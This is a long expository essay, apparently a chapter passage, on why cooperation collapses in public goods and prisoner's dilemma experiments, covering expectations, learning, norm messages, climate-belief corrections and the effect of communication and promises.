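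Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, report that most of their 616 participants in Switzerland showed signs of confusion when playing with computers, and most admitted to selfish motives. The usual method therefore probably counts too many people as conditional cooperators, though nobody has settled by how much.

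Confusion about the payoffs matters less to whether expectations cause defection than to what motivates it. Someone who gives little because he expects others to give little is acting on that expectation, even if he does so because he misunderstands the payoffs. But the remedy depends on whether he is confused. A group-oriented person will probably contribute more if he learns that others will contribute, while a confused person who wants only money will contribute nothing once he understands the payoffs, even if he expects others to contribute.

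Experiments with machine partners also show that people can defect without expecting their partner to defect. In nine experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play social dilemmas and similar games with either a person or an AI program. Players cooperated less with the program and exploited it more, even though they expected it to be as cooperative as a person, so their expectations can't explain the difference.

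This is a serious objection to the idea that people cooperate whenever they expect cooperation. It is less of a problem for the threshold account, in which players cooperate with a cooperator only if they would feel guilty enough about exploiting him. People presumably feel less guilty about exploiting a program. The Stockholm results also fit this account, since the community label made students more cooperative only when a person made the partner's choice.

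### How much defection can pessimism explain?

In the first Zurich experiment, the 22 conditional cooperators kept an average of 11.6 of their 20 tokens when they had to decide without knowing what the others would give. Together they kept about 255 tokens, or roughly 44 percent of all the tokens that the 44 students kept. The 13 free riders kept roughly another 41 percent, and students with other patterns kept the rest.

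Low expectations could therefore explain up to 44 percent of what these students failed to contribute, if we count as conditional cooperators only those who gave more whenever others did. This limit is generous because it assumes that every conditional cooperator would have given all 20 tokens if they had expected the others to do the same. In their contribution tables, most of them chose to give somewhat less than the others gave.

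Mistaken pessimism probably explains much less. The conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, and in their tables they seldom offered more than the others gave. If they followed their tables, they must have expected at least about 8 tokens from the others, more than the overall average of 6.7. As a group they were too hopeful, although some may have been too pessimistic. In the 2024 experiment by Struwe and colleagues, average expectations were close to what people gave, so correcting them would have made little difference to the average contribution.

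Larger gains would require people to expect more than others currently give, and free riders limit those gains. If all 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich had expected others to give 20 tokens and so had given everything themselves, the average contribution would have risen from about 7 tokens to nearly 13. Each of them would then have found that the others had given only 12 or 13 tokens on average.

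## How defection confirms the expectation over time

A conditional cooperator who expects the others to give 20 tokens and sees them give 12 or 13 will probably expect less of them next time. He will then contribute less, which gives the others a reason to lower their expectations. Contributions usually fall when people play a public goods game for several rounds. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a comparison of 237 such games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round.

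The fall in contributions could be a pessimistic expectation coming true. But it would also happen if players were gradually learning how to earn more or losing their concern for the group. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to track both what people expect and what they are willing to give.

### From one round to the next

Fischbacher and Gächter had students in Zurich fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. The students also played ten rounds in groups that the computer reshuffled every time. In each round, they guessed what the others would give, chose their own contributions, and then learned the group's total. The researchers could look up each guess in the student's table to see how much the student had said he would give.

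Both contributions and expectations fell in all six sessions, contributions by about 0.64 tokens a round and expectations by about 0.75. Students almost always gave less on average than they expected from the others. Fischbacher and Gächter found that a student's expectations changed roughly like this:

new expectation = 0.12 + 0.57 × (his last expectation) + 0.42 × (what the others gave last round).

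People moved their expectations somewhat less than halfway towards what they had just seen. For example, someone who expected the others to give 10 tokens would next expect about 8.3 if they gave 6, and would still expect about 10 if they gave 10.

The students' contributions fell between what they had offered in their tables and what they expected the others to give. In the average table, a student offered about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token the others gave. A student with that table who expected the others to give 10 tokens had therefore said he would give 5.2, but according to the estimates he actually gave about 7.4.

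A small shortfall of this kind is enough to make contributions collapse. Suppose everyone in a group at first expects the others to contribute 10 tokens each. In every round, they contribute 90 percent of what they expect from the others, and then expect the others to repeat what they just gave. They contribute 9 tokens in the first round, so they expect 9 in the second and contribute 8.1. By round ten they contribute 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. The table compares this group with three others that start with the same expectation.

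| What the members do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 90% of what they expect, then expect what they last saw | 9.0 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Give 90%, then move their expectations 40% of the way to what they last saw | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Give 75%, then move their expectations 40% of the way | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Give exactly what they expect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

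In the first three groups, each member finds in every round that the others gave less than he expected, even though none of the groups contains a free rider and nobody starts out with a low opinion of the others. He knows why he held back a little, but he can't see that the others held back for the same reason.

Fischbacher and Gächter ran similar calculations with simulated players who started from the students' real first-round choices. When each player contributed exactly what it expected the others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, even though expectations changed in the way they had estimated. When the players instead followed the students' real contribution tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Giving every player the same average table hardly changed the result until the last few rounds.

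Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up the decline. The average table would by itself bring contributions down to about 1.7 tokens, the level at which a player with that table gives exactly what the others give. But the table includes the free riders' zeros, so it is not quite the right evidence for their conclusion. The conclusion still seems right, because without the zeros contributions would fall from 8 tokens to about 2.8, even if nobody were a free rider.

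In these simulations, pessimism spreads the decline in contributions but does not start it. Expectations fall because contributions have fallen, and the researchers calculate that the way students updated their expectations could alone explain a drop of at most 14 percent over nine rounds. Slow updating helped sustain cooperation for a while. When simulated players expected exactly what they had last seen, contributions fell much faster than among the real students.

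### Good and bad starts

Under the 90 percent rule, a group that starts by expecting 5 tokens gives half as much in every round as a group that starts by expecting 10, but contributions in both groups fall toward zero. In the earlier population with a shared threshold, the starting expectation instead determined whether cooperation settled at 10 or 80 percent. If real groups are like that population, their starting expectations should have lasting effects.

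*Genetic Susceptibility for Individual Cooperation Preferences* (Mertins, Schote and colleagues, 2011) repeated the ten-round Zurich design and found that players' first expectations influenced what they expected in rounds two to four, but not after that. However, these players met a new group every round, so they could learn little from a bad first round about the people they would meet next.

Players who stay in the same group have more reason to remember how it started. In *Beware of Broken Windows!*, Beckenkamp, Engel and colleagues (2009) pooled public goods experiments with 405 groups of four, in most of which players could punish each other. Among players who gave the same amount in the first round, those who had seen the others give more also gave more in later rounds, by about 0.4 tokens for each extra token in the others' average.

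Only 40 of the groups stayed together and had no way to punish. In those groups, the estimates imply that if each of the other three players gave one more token in round one, a player gave about half a token more in round two and about a quarter of a token more in round ten. Where players changed groups and could not punish, there was no clear effect, though the data came from only eight separate sets of players.

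Controlling for a player's own first contribution makes it unlikely that generous players happened to be in generous groups, but it doesn't show that the first impression lasted. People who give a lot in round one tend to give a lot later too, so a player in round eight may be responding to what their groupmates gave in round seven. To isolate the first impression, an experimenter would have to vary what players see in the first round and then give them all similar partners.

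A good start is also not enough to keep cooperation going. In *First impressions are more important than early intervention*, Engel, Beckenkamp and colleagues (2014) report that cooperation became stable only when players both formed good first impressions and faced some risk of punishment. Without that risk, groups that started well gave more than other groups, but their contributions still declined.

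### Two paths in Honduras

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, report a more lasting split. They had 2,591 adults in 134 villages in western Honduras play ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras a round, in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day. The experimenters doubled each group's contributions and divided them equally among its members. Players knew the others came from their village, but not who they were or how many rounds there would be.

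The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but after round three the contributions formed two clusters, one low and one high. The table divides players by whether they gave at least 6 lempiras.

| Contribution in round 1 | Gave at least 6 in round 10 | Gave less than 6 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 (1,527 players) | 69% | 31% |
| Less than 6 (1,064 players) | 18% | 82% |

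Low contributors were more likely to stay low than high contributors were to stay high. One would expect this if bad experiences discourage people more easily than good ones encourage them, but also if some people simply want to keep their money and others gradually join them.

Papamichalis and colleagues think cooperation has a critical mass. Once about 60 percent of a village's players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village was more likely than not to finish on the high path. They take this as a sign that early cooperation encourages more cooperation.

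The percentages in the table would produce much the same threshold even if villagers had no effect on each other. If 60 percent of a village's players start high, 69 percent of them stay high and 18 percent of the rest join them, so about 49 percent finish high. In a village whose players are no more persistent than usual, most will finish high only if more than about 62 percent start high. Most villages also had several groups, whose members saw only their own group's results, so what players saw in the game could not have tipped a whole village.

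The reported "tipping point" of 5.75 lempiras is also odd. Players who gave less than that tended to give more in the next round, and players who gave more tended to give less. That would pull people towards the middle, whereas a threshold between two stable outcomes should push them apart.

The direct estimates of how players influenced each other disagree. In one model, what the other four gave in one round hardly predicts what a player gives in the next, while in another his giving follows theirs almost one for one. Papamichalis and colleagues rely on the second model, which compares each player with his own average and allows for anything that affected his whole village in the same round. If they are right, players responded strongly to each other within their groups. But they also find that most of the unexplained variation is between individuals and very little is between villages.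 The two paths are real, but they may result more from lasting differences between people than from expectations that came true.

### Mistakes that experience leaves alone

In all these games, a player who keeps his money still finds out what the others gave, but someone who decides not to trust a stranger often doesn't find out how the stranger would have responded. In the London experiment described earlier, the game ended as soon as the first mover defected, so he never learned whether his partner would have returned his cooperation.

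Suppose a first mover in that game meets a new partner each time. He has no idea how many people return cooperation, so he treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and ignores what he would do himself. He first gives his partner a 50 percent chance of returning cooperation. Since he needs only 43 percent, he cooperates. If the partner exploits him, his estimate falls to about 33 percent, according to the formula given earlier for learning from a sample, and he stops cooperating.

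If 55 percent of people return cooperation, about as many as in London, 45 percent of such players will stop cooperating after their first game. Another 11 percent will stop after their third, because their first partner returned cooperation but the next two did not. By then, more than half have given up on trusting strangers. They would have earned more on average by continuing to cooperate, but they will see no more evidence that could change their minds.

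These players started without prejudice and drew the right conclusion from each result, but they were unlucky and then stopped collecting evidence. A more patient player would carry on for longer, since he risks little by trying a few more times and could learn something useful for later games. A player who begins with too much trust keeps cooperating and soon discovers how often people let him down. Experience therefore corrects excessive trust more reliably than excessive suspicion, so a population whose first guesses are right on average can become too pessimistic.

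In an experiment published in Psychological Science, the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether fuller feedback makes people less suspicious. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who got feedback about everyone, including people they had not trusted, became less cynical than those who got no feedback or got feedback only about the people they had trusted.

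The last comparison matters most, because people usually get that kind of one-sided feedback outside the laboratory. The comparison suggests that experience can fail to correct distrust even when people are paying attention and would benefit from being right. It doesn't show that one-sided feedback caused their distrust. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another possible cause: people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes, on the principle of "better safe than sorry".

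In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called a situation in which such mistakes persist a "self-confirming equilibrium". Each player makes the best choice given his beliefs, and nothing he observes contradicts those beliefs. He may still be wrong about what would happen if he chose differently.

If every first mover in the London game believed that only 40 percent of people would return cooperation, they would all defect. No second mover would get to choose, so no first mover would see anything that conflicted with his belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because 55 percent of second movers would actually return cooperation, so a first mover would gain by cooperating.

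In the population with a shared threshold, by contrast, the pessimists' predictions were correct, and none of them could profit by cooperating alone.

In a repeated public goods game, a player sees how much the others gave, so he can't go on believing that they gave nothing if they gave a lot. But he never sees what they would have given if he had been more generous earlier. If they stopped contributing because he did, he is in the same position as the competitor in the triangle hypothesis.

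### Do players stop being conditional cooperators?

So far we have assumed that players' expectations change while their willingness to return cooperation stays the same. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) tested that assumption in *The stability of conditional cooperation* with 134 people in Trento. Participants played a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which each player had 100 tokens and could send the other 0, 50 or 100. The recipient got three times the amount sent. One player moved first and the other responded.

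Before each of ten rounds, every player stated what he would do as first mover and how he would respond as second mover to each of the three possible transfers. The computer then assigned each player a role and a new partner. In effect, players filled in a short version of the Zurich table ten times.

Two-thirds of the players began as conditional cooperators. The next table gives the share whose first-round pattern was also their most common one in the last five rounds.

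| How they responded as second movers in round 1 | Share who still mostly responded that way in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing, whatever the first mover sent | 77% |
| Sent exactly what the first mover sent | 30% |
| Sent more when the first mover did, but did not match exactly | 48% |

Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody went the other way. Lower expectations can't directly explain this, because a second mover who now expects nothing from his partner can still promise to send 100 tokens if the partner sends 100. Players who withdrew that promise had become less willing to reciprocate.

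Players who expected others to reward a high transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves. But even after controlling for these expectations, Andreozzi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative response fell by about a sixth each round.

There are several possible reasons why players returned cooperation less often over time. Conditional cooperators may respond to what others are like as well as to what they do, so after meeting several people who exploit cooperation, they may no longer feel that they owe it to anyone. If so, expecting selfishness does more damage than a change of forecast alone could, because it also makes players less willing to return kindness. Selfish players may also have needed time to notice that returning cooperation to a stranger earns them nothing. Some may have cooperated early to encourage people they would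 meet again, then stopped as the end approached.

To test the first reason, Andreozzi and colleagues told half of the players who moved first how their partners would have responded to every possible transfer. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly conditional cooperation declined. The researchers think this suggests that learning about the game mattered more than learning about other people. This evidence is weak, because a player who sent tokens and got nothing back could learn about other people without the extra information.

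The result conflicts with the one from Zurich, where the tables looked much the same whether students filled them in before or after the ten rounds. But Fischbacher and Gächter compared different people, about 70 in each order, so they could not see whether any one person had changed. Among the students who filled in the tables first, 14 entered only zeros, compared with 18 among those who played first. That difference could easily be due to chance, but they could also have missed a moderate move towards free riding. The players in Trento also had ten chances to reconsider, each after seeing their earnings from the last round.

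Andreozzi and colleagues cite two studies that may reconcile these findings. In one, the mix of types stayed fairly stable over five rounds, but almost two-thirds of the participants changed type. In the other, which tested people three times over five months, nearly half changed type. The mix can therefore stay stable while many individuals change, although neither study found the steady move towards defection seen in Trento.

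### Learning what pays

Burton-Chellew and Guérin think the decline happens mostly because players learn how to make money. They put participants in fixed groups of four for nine rounds and varied what the groups saw after each round. The amounts below are percentage points of the amount each player could contribute.

| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
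|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 points |
| What the others gave | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 points |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players saw their earnings as when they saw what the others gave. This suggests that disappointment with others was not the only reason players gave less, since seeing what the others gave should then have been enough to produce the full decline. Groups that saw no results also gave gradually less, although they had nothing to confirm or contradict their expectations.

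A player who sees only his earnings can work out what the others gave. If he contributed 10 of his 20 tokens and earned 18, the pot must have held 20 tokens, so the other three gave 10 between them. Conditional cooperators could therefore have responded to each other in the groups that saw only earnings. But in that case, showing players their earnings as well as the others' contributions should have made no difference, because it gave them no new information. It made the decline about 1.5 points a round faster.

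Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that players didn't understand the payoffs at first, and learned from seeing them. The players' behaviour towards computers supports this. Before the nine rounds, they gave an average of 41 percent of their tokens to a pot shared with computers that chose at random. Afterwards they gave 27 to 35 percent, and those who had seen their earnings reduced their contributions the most. A lower opinion of other people wouldn't explain why they gave less to a pot that benefited nobody else.

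But the researchers go too far in calling the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible. They estimate that it sped up the decline by 0.9 points a round, but their data are compatible with anything from a slowdown of about half a point to a speedup of 2.2 points. The upper end of that range is larger than the estimated effect of also showing players their earnings. Seeing earnings may also affect people who understand the game. A player who sees that he ended the round with 16 tokens when he could have kept 20 may feel more exploited than one who sees only that the others gave little.

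Burton-Chellew and Guérin did not ask players what they expected, because they feared the question would make people think about the others and match them. Their experiment can therefore show that earnings speed up the decline, but not how much of the rest of the decline came from falling expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter measured expectations in every round, but they gave all their groups the same feedback, so they could not separate the effect of disappointment from that of learning what pays.

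Fischbacher and Gächter recall that when the economist James Andreoni restarted a public goods game in 1988, people began to cooperate again. This is hard to explain by learning alone, because players who had just learned that contributing costs them money would hardly have forgotten it. Some of them may have hoped that the others would also make a new start.

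## Telling people how others behave

A restart may give players hope, but they learn nothing new about each other from it. An experimenter or a campaigner can instead tell people how much others cooperate. This message can break the loop only if people believe it, it raises their expectations above their thresholds, and what they see afterwards confirms it.

In the earlier population, everyone expects 10 percent of people to cooperate, and 10 percent do. Another 70 percent would cooperate if they expected at least half of the others to. Suppose everyone hears, truthfully, that 80 percent of people in a similar town cooperate. If they move their expectations 40 percent of the way to this figure, about as far as the Zurich players moved towards what they had just seen, they will expect 38 percent. Nobody's behaviour will change, and the message will soon seem naive. If they move 60 percent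 of the way, they will expect 52 percent, so the 70 percent will start to cooperate and total cooperation will rise to 80 percent.

The message also has to reach enough people. If only 30 percent of the conditional cooperators hear it, cooperation rises to 31 percent at most. Those who believed the message then see that fewer people cooperate than they expected, and they go back to defecting.

### Bad news in Bonn, good news in London

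Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen (2011) tested messages of both kinds in *Can we manage first impressions in cooperation problems?* *How Norms Guide Behavior in an Uncertain World* (Kurschilgen, 2013) describes the design. Groups of four played the usual public goods game with 20 tokens each for ten rounds. After seeing the contributions in each round, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, and the victims could retaliate. Kurschilgen and his colleagues chose this version because they expected moderate cooperation, so a message could either raise or lower it.

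Earlier groups had played the game without any message, and those in Bonn had cooperated far more than those in London. The researchers therefore showed new players in Bonn examples of poor cooperation and new players in London examples of good cooperation. The examples appeared on an extra page, as graphs of contributions in four earlier groups. Players knew that the examples had been selected and that everyone in their group had the same page. According to the Max Planck Society, the examples of poor cooperation came from London.

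| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Groups | Round 1 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, no message | 17 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| Bonn, bad news | 15 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| London, no message | 12 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| London, good news | 16 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

Without a message, players contributed 82 percent of their tokens in Bonn and about 43 percent in London. After the bad news, players in Bonn contributed 54 percent, or 51 percent according to the Max Planck Society. They contributed all 20 tokens only 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the message. They still gave much less in the tenth round.

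The Max Planck Society was a little harsh when it reported in 2011 that good examples had not worked the same way. Players in London gave 3.3 tokens more with the good news than without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but with so few groups the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Contributions also held up better over time after the good news, and this difference was significant. Still, the good news had almost no effect in the first round, when a message about other groups should matter most because players have not yet seen how their own group behaves.

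The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign which players got a message. The groups without a message came from earlier studies, and the researchers chose where to try each message after seeing how those groups had behaved. If the early Bonn groups happened to be unusually cooperative and the early London groups unusually stingy, later groups would probably have been closer to average even without a message. Chance could explain part of the fall in Bonn and the rise in London, though probably not all of Bonn's fall of almost six tokens.

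### What the messages did to expectations

Kurschilgen and his colleagues also asked 96 people in Jena to read the instructions and guess the average first-round contribution, and paid €4 for an exact guess. People who read the version without a message guessed 10.3 tokens on average. Those who read the bad news guessed 8.0, and those who read the good news guessed 13.0.

Good news raised expectations by 2.7 tokens, at least as much as bad news lowered them (2.2 tokens). But first-round contributions fell by 3.9 tokens in Bonn and rose by only 0.1 in London. If the players in London reacted like the people in Jena, they expected more of each other but gave almost no more in the first round.

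Kurschilgen suggests that they were not sure enough of their new hopes to act on them. In Jena, people who expected less were more confident in their guesses. He estimates that someone who expected 15 tokens was about 18 percent less confident than someone who expected 5. This fits Hashidate's idea that people need to trust a hopeful forecast before they will act on it. However, average confidence was about the same whether people got good news, bad news or no news, and nobody asked the players in London how confident they were.

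Engel and colleagues found that bad news also made punishment less effective at raising contributions. Perhaps players who thought low contributions were normal took a fine as an insult rather than a fair reprimand. The extra page also mentioned how much players in earlier experiments had retaliated, which may have changed how people punished and how they reacted to punishment. Groups that had started badly lost their main means of recovery, although the bad news, according to UniDistance's summary of the project, "said nothing about their own group."

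The effect was the same whether all four members got the news or only one did. If the other three knew nothing, they must have been responding to what the informed member did. One person's pessimism can apparently lead a whole group to contribute less, at least when the group stays together and can see what that person contributes.

### Only surprising news matters

Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen (2021) conclude in *Managing expectations* that news matters when it is surprising, and no longer describe bad news as simply more powerful than good news. In a cooperative environment people already expect cooperation, so only bad news affects them, while in an uncooperative one it is good news that matters. Whether the news was public or private made no difference.

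Suppose players hear about groups that gave 17 tokens and move their expectations 40 percent of the way to that figure. Someone who expected 16 tokens will now expect 16.4, and someone who expected 8 will expect 11.6. The news has almost no effect on the first player, but it could take the second past his threshold.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The average contribution in London had already risen after good news in the earlier experiment, so the main change is how much weight the researchers give that rise. But the surprise account doesn't explain why good news had so little effect in the first round in London when it clearly raised expectations in Jena.

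If telling people how cooperative others are works by surprising them, it should work best where they most underestimate others' cooperation. But people may also find the most surprising news the hardest to believe.

### Correcting beliefs about climate change

Climate change looks like a good case for this kind of message. Americans underestimate public support for climate policies by nearly half (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*). People who would change their habits if others did might be waiting for each other, and telling them so would take little effort.

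Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tried this with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Participants estimated what share of their compatriots believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average estimate was too low in every country, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia (63.5 percent, when the true figure was 71) to 20.8 points in Brazil (67.2 percent, when it was 88).

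The researchers then reminded all participants of their own estimates and told a random half the true figure from a recent survey. They measured the effect among participants who themselves believed in human-caused climate change. Learning the figure may have made these people slightly more willing to express their opinion to strangers, by 0.05 standard deviations. It did not make them more willing to change their lifestyle or more supportive of government action. The estimated effect on willingness to change their lifestyle was −0.01 standard deviations, and the data make an increase of more than about 0.08 unlikely.

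Geiger and colleagues point to a similar result from a comparison of climate messages in 63 countries, where a message that most people see climate change as a global emergency did not lead to more climate action. Some earlier studies found larger effects, but many of them used invented figures. Researchers can make an invented figure as encouraging as they like, so it may surprise people more than the true figure would.

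In *Homo cooperans*, a message about worldwide concern raised cooperation modestly, but with more than 100,000 participants, that experiment could detect much smaller effects.

### Saying and doing

People's views on the climate only roughly predict what they will do about it. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and two colleagues, describes five experiments on both, with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. In one, participants said whether they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then had the chance to do it. They also guessed how many others had said yes and how many had donated. Milligan reports the results.

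| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were willing to donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

People slightly underestimated what others said and greatly overestimated what others did. Tiede and his colleagues attribute both errors to the familiar tendency to guess towards the middle. If they are right, people can underestimate support for a popular policy without having a low opinion of others.

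Other research has found underestimation even where money was at stake. In *society might be greener than you think*, participants underestimated how much others would donate to offset carbon emissions. The pull towards the middle could affect guesses about how much people give differently from guesses about how many people give anything.

In their last two experiments, Tiede and his colleagues told some people that 68 percent were willing to donate, told others that 4 percent had donated, and gave a third group no figure. Milligan writes that people who heard the 68 percent figure said they were more willing to donate. The researchers write more cautiously in their abstract that correcting people's beliefs about others "partly affected" stated willingness, while the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* says that it did not increase willingness. In all three accounts,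 actual donations did not clearly change.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people donate. If the five experiments were about equally large, each message went to roughly 340 people per experiment. At a donation rate of 4 percent, about 14 of them would have donated. Even if a message had raised the number of donors by half, to about 21, the difference could still have looked like chance.

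### Why correction may fail

One possibility is that people don't take in the correction. Geiger and colleagues tested this with 219 people in Brazil. Climate-change believers who had just seen the true figure of 88 percent estimated on average that 73 percent of Brazilians agreed with them. Those who had not seen it estimated 64 percent, so the message closed less than half of the gap.

That is still a real change, but it did not carry over to what people expected others to do. Without the message, people across the 11 countries expected about 55 percent of their compatriots to make at least some changes to their lifestyle. The message raised that figure by only 1.5 points, a rise that could be due to chance. A conditional cooperator deciding whether to fly less wants to know whether others will fly less, but he learns from the message only that they believe in climate change.

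People may also have good reason to doubt the corrected figure. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues asked 1,599 German politicians or their offices what share of Germans would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. Their guesses were 29 percentage points below the result of an online survey of the public and 56 points below that of the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed people by telephone. Both surveys were nationally representative and asked the same question, but their results differed by about 27 points, so the corrected figure depends on which survey is used.

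Another explanation is that the correction doesn't take people past their thresholds. No one measured thresholds in these studies, but in all 11 countries people already thought, on average, that at least 62 percent of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. Most people who need a majority on their side before they act would therefore have thought they had one, so telling them that the majority is larger gives them no new reason to act.

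The 68 percent figure in Tiede's experiments may have had the opposite problem. In the experiment with WWF, 37 percent had said they would donate and 4 percent did, a ratio of about one in nine. A shrewd listener who applied that ratio to the 68 percent would expect only about 7 percent to donate. That is far below the 23 percent that people guessed when nobody had told them anything, so the figure could discourage him.

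Correct figures could also discourage people who had been too optimistic. Only about 48 percent of participants in Indonesia had clearly underestimated the consensus, compared with about 70 percent in Germany. The average effect might therefore be zero because some people did more after the message and others did less. If so, the message should have worked better in Brazil, where climate-change believers had guessed about 14 points too low, than in Indonesia, where they had guessed slightly too high. But Geiger and colleagues found that its effects varied little between countries, which counts against both this explanation and the idea that the message works wherever it is surprising enough.

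The message that only 4 percent had donated is a more direct test, since most people probably expected more. Donations did not clearly fall, but they had little room to fall. A drop would be easier to see in something that many people do. It might also matter who is discouraged. *Society might be greener than you think* reports that the people who live most sustainably overestimate how sustainably others live, while those who live least sustainably underestimate it. Telling everyone the true average could encourage the second group but disappoint the first.

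Some climate-friendly acts may not depend much on what people expect of others. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) surveyed 1,667 people in Ireland and found that those more willing to act expected more willingness from others. This link was stronger than the general tendency to underestimate others. The paper treats it as false consensus, in which people assume that others are like themselves. If that is the whole explanation, correcting people's view of others would not change their own behaviour.

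The University of Erfurt stresses practical obstacles instead. A tenant who wants to replace his gas boiler can't do it without his landlord, however many of his neighbours have replaced theirs. Tiede also told Milligan that more people might have donated if they had had more time and a choice of charity. These obstacles could explain why so few of the people who were willing to donate did so, and a message about other people doesn't remove them.

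People may still respond to each other when they decide what to do for the climate. Those who donate to WWF in an online survey cannot see whether anyone else donates, and nobody sees their gift, so it can neither reward another person's trust nor give anyone a reason to follow. The players in Bonn, by contrast, saw after every round what the others had given. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who did not take part in Tiede's study, told Milligan that people may need to hear such messages repeatedly or experience the norm for themselves. She expects visible behaviour, such as protesting or not eating meat, to influence others more than private donations do.

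## Communication, choice of partners and sorting by type

Even after hearing how cooperative strangers are, people have to guess what their own partners will do, unless they can talk to them first and ask. *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the psychologist Morton Deutsch ran in 1958. Players cooperated 71 percent of the time when they could communicate with their partners and 36 percent when they could not.

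Later experiments support this. Sally's meta-analysis, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), covered 35 years of research and found that communication predicted cooperation better than group size or the reward for defecting did. Balliet (2010) combined 45 results in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, there is about a 76 percent chance that a random person who has talked to the others will be more cooperative than one who has not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It was also larger in bigger groups, where each person has more people to be unsure of.

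### Promises, group identity or expectations?

Talking may lead someone to expect more cooperation from others. It may also make him care more about them, or lead him to make a promise that he doesn't want to break. A promise alone could be enough to make him cooperate. The player from earlier, whose guilt about exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 points, has a threshold belief of 1/2. If he has promised to cooperate and would lose another half point by breaking his word, whatever his partner does, his threshold falls to 1/4. If he would lose more than 1 point by breaking his word, he cooperates even if he is certain that his partner will defect.

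In a 1977 experiment, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee varied what people could talk about. Meleady and colleagues report that 27 percent cooperated without any discussion and 35 percent after discussing something unrelated. Cooperation rose to 74 percent when groups could discuss the dilemma itself, and to 84 percent when everyone also announced what they intended to do. So getting acquainted wasn't enough, but discussing the dilemma could have worked in any of the three ways.

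In 1988 John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes let some people discuss whether to give up their money for the benefit of their group, then unexpectedly announced that the money would go to a different group. Of those who had discussed it, 59 percent still gave, compared with 30 percent of those who had not. They had learned nothing new about the people who would benefit, so they can't have given because they had come to like or trust them. They may have felt bound by what they had said, or expected the rest of their own group to keep to what it had agreed and not wanted to be the exception. Dawes and his colleagues put more weight on group identity.

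In *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) tested whether discussion raises cooperation through promises or through group identity. They varied how much a contribution helped the group in a study of 441 female students. People who give because they care about the group should give more readily when it does more good, while people who have promised to give should do so either way. Discussion raised cooperation just as much when a contribution did little good, which favours promises. Kerr and three other colleagues later found that people kept their word even when nobody could check. They told some groups that the video recorder had destroyed the tape of their discussion and that nobody would ever learn who had given what. These groups cooperated as much as groups whose members knew that the others would find out.

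This evidence counts against group identity as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out expectations, because each member of a group that agrees to cooperate both makes a promise and hears the others make theirs.

### What talking does to expectations

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) measured expectations directly in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*. They analysed the choices of 276 people in Amsterdam who each played a prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0. Some met their partner only after choosing, while others first met for ten seconds in silence or talked for two minutes. In one version of the conversation, players could not make promises or say anything else that a later choice might turn into a lie.

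| What happened before the choice | Expected chance of cooperation, before meeting | Expected chance, after meeting and choosing | Share who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 38% | 34% | 21% | 4% |
| Silent meeting | 40% | 37% | 24% | 8% |
| Talk without promises | 45% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| Free talk | 52% | 70% | 77% | 68% |

Talking to the partner made a difference, but seeing the partner made almost none. People who were about to talk freely expected more cooperation even before meeting their partners, presumably because they foresaw that promises would help. Of the 61 people who made some kind of promise, 54 cooperated, compared with three of the 13 who made none.

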